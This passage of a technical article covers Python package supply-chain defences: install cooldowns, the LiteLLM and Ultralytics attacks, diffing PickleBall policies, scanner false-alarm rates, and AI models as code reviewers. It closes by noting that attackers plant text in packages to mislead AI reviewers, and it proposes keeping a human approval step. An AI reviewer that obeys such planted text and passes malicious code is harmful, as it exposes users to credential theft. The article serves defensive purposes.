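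In uv, the setting is `exclude-newer`. In pip, it is `uploaded-prior-to`. Pip 26.0 accepted only a fixed date, and PyPI announced relative periods for version 26.1. The configuration for three days looks like this:

```
# uv
[tool.uv]
exclude-newer = "P3D"

# pip
[install]
uploaded-prior-to = P3D
```

PyPI recommends setting the cooldown for the whole computer, so that it applies every time someone runs the installer.

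Several other tools, including npm, pnpm and GitHub's dependency-update service Dependabot, added similar features in 2025 and 2026. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) attributes these additions to concern about malicious releases. Many developers were already updating late, but out of inattention or reluctance rather than caution.

The times in the table suggest that a delay of even one day would have been enough. The 2024 Ultralytics attack is a reason for a somewhat longer delay, since its poisoned versions were available for more than 12 hours. Three days is about 19 times as long as the telnyx exposure and leaves time for weekends and slower investigations. @IT's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体* reports that GMO Flatt Security, a Japanese company, imposes a three-day delay on PyPI packages for users of its protection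 service. The company says none of those users was harmed by the October release, which is plausible because PyPI had removed it within two hours.

These examples are biased towards attacks that people noticed quickly. The backdoor in XZ Utils went undiscovered long enough for Jia Tan to publish a second release containing it. Waiting a few days before using a new release does not reliably protect against an attacker that patient.

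A pip cooldown also covers only what pip installs. In October, LiteLLM's poisoned Docker images remained available until 14:20 UTC, an hour longer than the Python package. Wang explains that the team first had to wake the people with access to the Docker registry. Anyone who downloaded the image tagged "latest" received the malware regardless of their pip settings.

### Late security fixes

The main drawback of waiting is that it also delays security fixes. Real Python's *Supply Chain Security for the Age of AI-Speed Exploits* warns that AI has made it easier to turn a bug fix into a working attack, so attacks now arrive within hours of a fix and sometimes before it. A user who waits three days to install the fix may be open to attack for most of that time.

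The update tools Dependabot and Renovate ignore cooldowns for security updates by default. Users of pip and uv can set the cooldown to zero for one installation, but they first have to know that they need the fix. PyPI therefore recommends combining a cooldown with a scanner that checks installed packages for known vulnerabilities.

Exempting a security fix from the delay removes the protection for that release, and an attacker could poison a fix like any other release. When attackers are already exploiting a serious flaw, installing the fix immediately is usually still better. For routine updates, waiting a few days makes very little difference to most users.

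### If everybody waits

A common objection to cooldowns is that they work only if other people install new releases sooner and discover the malware. If everyone waited three days, the malware might still be undiscovered when they all installed it on the fourth.

The March attack gives this objection some support. The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* reports that the attack was discovered when LiteLLM crashed inside Cursor, a code editor. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the attacker had not intended the crash. The malware started a new copy of Python, which ran the same start-up file and started another, until the computer ran out of memory. The computer's owner, Callum McMahon, traced the problem to LiteLLM and published the findings. Without the attacker's mistake, users might have taken much longer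 to notice the attack.

The usual reply is that scanners check releases as soon as they are published. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* says that its tools blocked the March releases within seconds. Sonatype, like Aisle, sells security products. Quick detection is also less impressive if the scanner flags many harmless releases.

OpenSSF Package Analysis, which examines packages automatically, also identified version 1.82.8 as malicious. GCVE's *MAL-2026-2144 (PYSEC-2026-2)* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability database, dates this finding to 11:15 UTC. LiteLLM says the poisoned versions became available at 10:39. If PyPI measured from the same moment, the automatic finding came about 43 minutes before the first report to PyPI. It probably helped few people at the time, because the public collection of malicious packages did not import it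 until two days later, according to OSV's *MAL-2026-2144* (2026).

The reply is stronger for the October attack, because several companies detected it within minutes. But the release stayed available for more than an hour and a half after Aisle detected it. A cooldown gives PyPI time to act on a warning, whether it comes from a scanner or a victim.

An attacker could still write code that does nothing suspicious for the first few days. A scanner that runs the package might miss it, although one that reads the code could find it. Edits like `GreetingModel` are harder for both kinds of scanner to detect because they do no harm by themselves. But they change the policy, and a user can compare the new policy with the old one.

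### Comparing import lists

Most of a PickleBall policy consists of allowed imports, of which the 16 libraries' policies have between 767 and 1,816. The FlagEmbedding update gives some idea of how much such a list can change when nobody has attacked the library. Kellas and colleagues measured the similarity of the policies before and after the update with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of entries that two lists share by the number of different entries in the two lists together:

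J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The result was 90%. In the researchers' main test, the policy for FlagEmbedding had 773 allowed imports. Suppose that the lists before and after the update both had 773 entries and shared *k* of them. Together they then had 1,546 − *k* different entries, so:

*k* / (1,546 − *k*) = 0.9, which gives *k* ≈ 732

If the list stayed the same size, the update would therefore have removed about 41 entries and added about 41. If the update only added entries, about 86 would be new, and if it only removed entries, none would be. The published index does not separate imports from invocations, but there are too few invocations to change the estimate much.

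If an attacker had added one class to a release like this, a reviewer would have had to find it among about 41 legitimate additions. The reviewer would have to repeat this work after each release, and few people are likely to keep doing it carefully.

### Comparing invocation lists

The lists of allowed invocations have only 61 to 64 entries, and a new entry there is more serious because it lets a model file call another function.

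New invocations may also be rare, since most libraries seem to add none to PickleBall's shared material. If a library that has never added one does so, a reviewer can ask why a model would need that function.

A reviewer may not be able to tell from a function's name whether it is malicious. `print` would look out of place in a policy for loading models, but an attacker can also define a new function in the library and give it a suitable name, as the Ultralytics attacker did with `safe_run`. The reviewer should therefore read the function and the class whose `__reduce__` method returns it.

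Kellas and colleagues compared invocations between libraries, not between successive versions, so it is unclear how often honest releases add one. The number of false alarms depends heavily on this rate. Let *p* be the share of releases in which an attacker has added an invocation, and *b* the share of benign releases that add one. If the comparison raises an alarm for every new invocation, the share of alarms that are real is:

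*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

The table below uses a hypothetical *p* of 1 in 1,000, so 10,000 releases would produce ten real alarms. The last column assumes that a user follows 16 libraries that each publish one release a week.

| Benign releases that add an invocation | False alarms per 10,000 releases | Share of alarms that are real | False alarms per year for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 50% | About 1 |
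| 1% | 100 | 9% | About 8 |
| 5% | 500 | 2% | About 42 |
| 14.7% | 1,469 | 0.7% | About 122 |

The first three rates are hypothetical. The last comes from the study by Ohm and colleagues and is the share of patch updates to popular npm packages that needed a new module or global object. These differ from PickleBall's invocations, so the last rate only shows what could happen if new invocations were equally common.

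There are no known attacks on PickleBall policies, so the true value of *p* is probably far below 1 in 1,000. Almost every alarm would then be false, whichever row of the table is most accurate. Eight false alarms a year would be little work if each took a few minutes to check, but with 122 a year, the user might start approving new entries without reading them.

Like a frozen policy, the comparison needs a clean starting point. Users should compare each new policy with the last one they approved, and keep using the approved one until they have checked the change.

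### Changes behind the same names

Comparing policies cannot reveal an edit to a function that the policy already allows, such as the extra line in `read_weights_to_tensor`. It also cannot reveal a new class whose `__reduce__` method returns a function that is already allowed.

The Ultralytics attack would probably have left PickleBall's policy unchanged too, so someone who compared only policies would have received no warning of it.

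Comparing the code of two versions would reveal these changes. In the toy library, it would immediately show the extra line in `read_weights_to_tensor`. It would also help against an attack like the one on dforge-mcp, where the malicious line was in both the package and the repository but not in the last clean version.

A large library may change hundreds of lines in an ordinary release, however, so a reviewer needs a way to narrow them down. A tool could report changes only in code that can run while a model loads: the functions on the invocation list, the `__new__` and `__setstate__` methods of permitted classes, and any functions that these call. PickleBall does not do this. Following calls in Python is difficult for the same reasons that inferring types is, and the tool would need a different method for PyTorch's compiled code.

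Even this narrower comparison would miss code that runs before loading. Comparing the file lists of two versions can help detect some of this code. According to OSV, the attacker added the start-up files `cook.pth`, `cook.py` and `sitecustomize.py` to LiteLLM 1.107.0. Version 1.82.8 had also contained a new start-up file, `litellm_init.pth`.

An alarm for new start-up files would therefore have caught both of these releases without anyone reading the malicious code. Few libraries have a good reason to add such a file, so false alarms would probably be rare. But attackers could avoid the alarm by changing an existing file, as they did in LiteLLM 1.82.7.

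### Scanning PyPI

Most users will not compare versions themselves. They rely mainly on researchers and security companies to examine new packages. PyPI receives about 700 to 800 new projects a day. It works with outside researchers who scan them and report malware through a special channel. Reports from trusted researchers carry extra weight and can trigger an automatic quarantine, as they did for telnyx.

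Three research groups have tested their detectors on packages from PyPI:

| Study | What the researchers scanned | Malicious packages | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) | PyPI from March to June 2024 | 219, all confirmed by PyPI | None among the reports, but the researchers checked each one by hand first |
| *One Detector Fits All* (2025) | 91,949 packages in 37 days | 2.48 per day | About 2 per day |
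| *LLM-Enhanced Hierarchical Heterogeneous Graph Representation Learning for Malicious Python Package Detection* (2026) | Over 20,000 new packages in four months | 19, all confirmed by PyPI | Up to 13, the reports that PyPI did not confirm |

A detector's usefulness depends heavily on its false-alarm rate. The researchers tuned the second detector to flag 0.1% of harmless packages, and slightly more than half of the packages it flagged were malicious. They processed about 2,500 packages a day, so a 10% false-alarm rate would have meant about 250 false alarms daily.

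The same researchers used a rate of 10% in a second test, on 1,596 packages that a large software company had adopted. It averaged only 1.24 false alarms a day, because the company had far fewer packages to check. An organisation that uses a few dozen machine learning libraries can therefore tolerate a much more sensitive scanner than PyPI can.

In the second and third studies, the detectors found about one malicious package per 1,000. Such packages are usually malicious from the start, like those that imitate popular libraries. PyPI points out that the LiteLLM attack was different because someone added malware to a package that many people already used. Poisoned releases of established libraries are much rarer, so a larger share of a scanner's alarms about them would be false.

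Poisoned releases of machine learning libraries may also be harder to recognise. In *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, only 4.2% of the malicious packages ran their code on import, as Ultralytics 8.3.45 did. The third detector's paper attributes its unconfirmed reports to network connections, which legitimate libraries also make. LiteLLM makes such connections in normal use.

None of these results shows how many malicious packages the detectors missed, because nobody knows how many there were. An automated analysis of LiteLLM 1.107.0 suggests that detectors can miss even a well-known attack. OSV's record includes a description of that version from Amazon Inspector, a vulnerability scanner, which says the package contained no code to steal credentials and nothing unusual in its `.pth` files, even though the same entry lists the version as malicious. Amazon Inspector supplied the description eight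 days after the attack, when other companies had already described the malware in detail. The reason for the contradiction is unknown.

Detection does not always stop a package from spreading. People had downloaded the 219 packages in *Cutting the Gordian Knot* 39,420 times in three months. The paper also reports more than 4,500 malicious packages on mirrors, which are copies of PyPI that other organisations maintain. Removing a package from PyPI does not protect users of a mirror that keeps it.

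### AI systems as reviewers

Language models can read an entire change and explain what is suspicious about it. The third detector in the table uses one to help interpret code and runs without human intervention. It found 19 packages that were confirmed as malware, although PyPI did not confirm about 40% of its reports.

Other studies have also had trouble with false alarms. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) summarises earlier work in which models recognised threats but also flagged many harmless packages, and sometimes gave different answers about the same code. One of those studies concluded that the models needed better calibration more than better detection. All this work used models older than those available in late 2026, so current false-alarm rates may well be lower.

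AI also helped during the March attack, after a person had become suspicious. Willison (2026) describes how McMahon used Anthropic's Claude to investigate the crash. Claude inspected a fresh copy of LiteLLM in an isolated container, confirmed that the malicious file was in the version on PyPI, and suggested reporting it to PyPI's security team. This was easier than monitoring thousands of releases, because McMahon already knew which package to examine.

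Comparing policies could give a language model a similarly narrow task. If a release added an invocation, the language model could read the new function and the class that returned it, then judge whether loading a model should require that function. This would suit edits like `GreetingModel`, which contain none of the network connections or password theft that ordinary scanners look for. There seems to be no published test of this approach.

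Attackers already put text into packages to mislead AI reviewers, so the model should not be able to approve a new entry on its own. It could flag suspicious entries while the old policy stayed in force. If planted text made the model label `say_hello` harmless, the loader would still block the function until a person added it to the policy.
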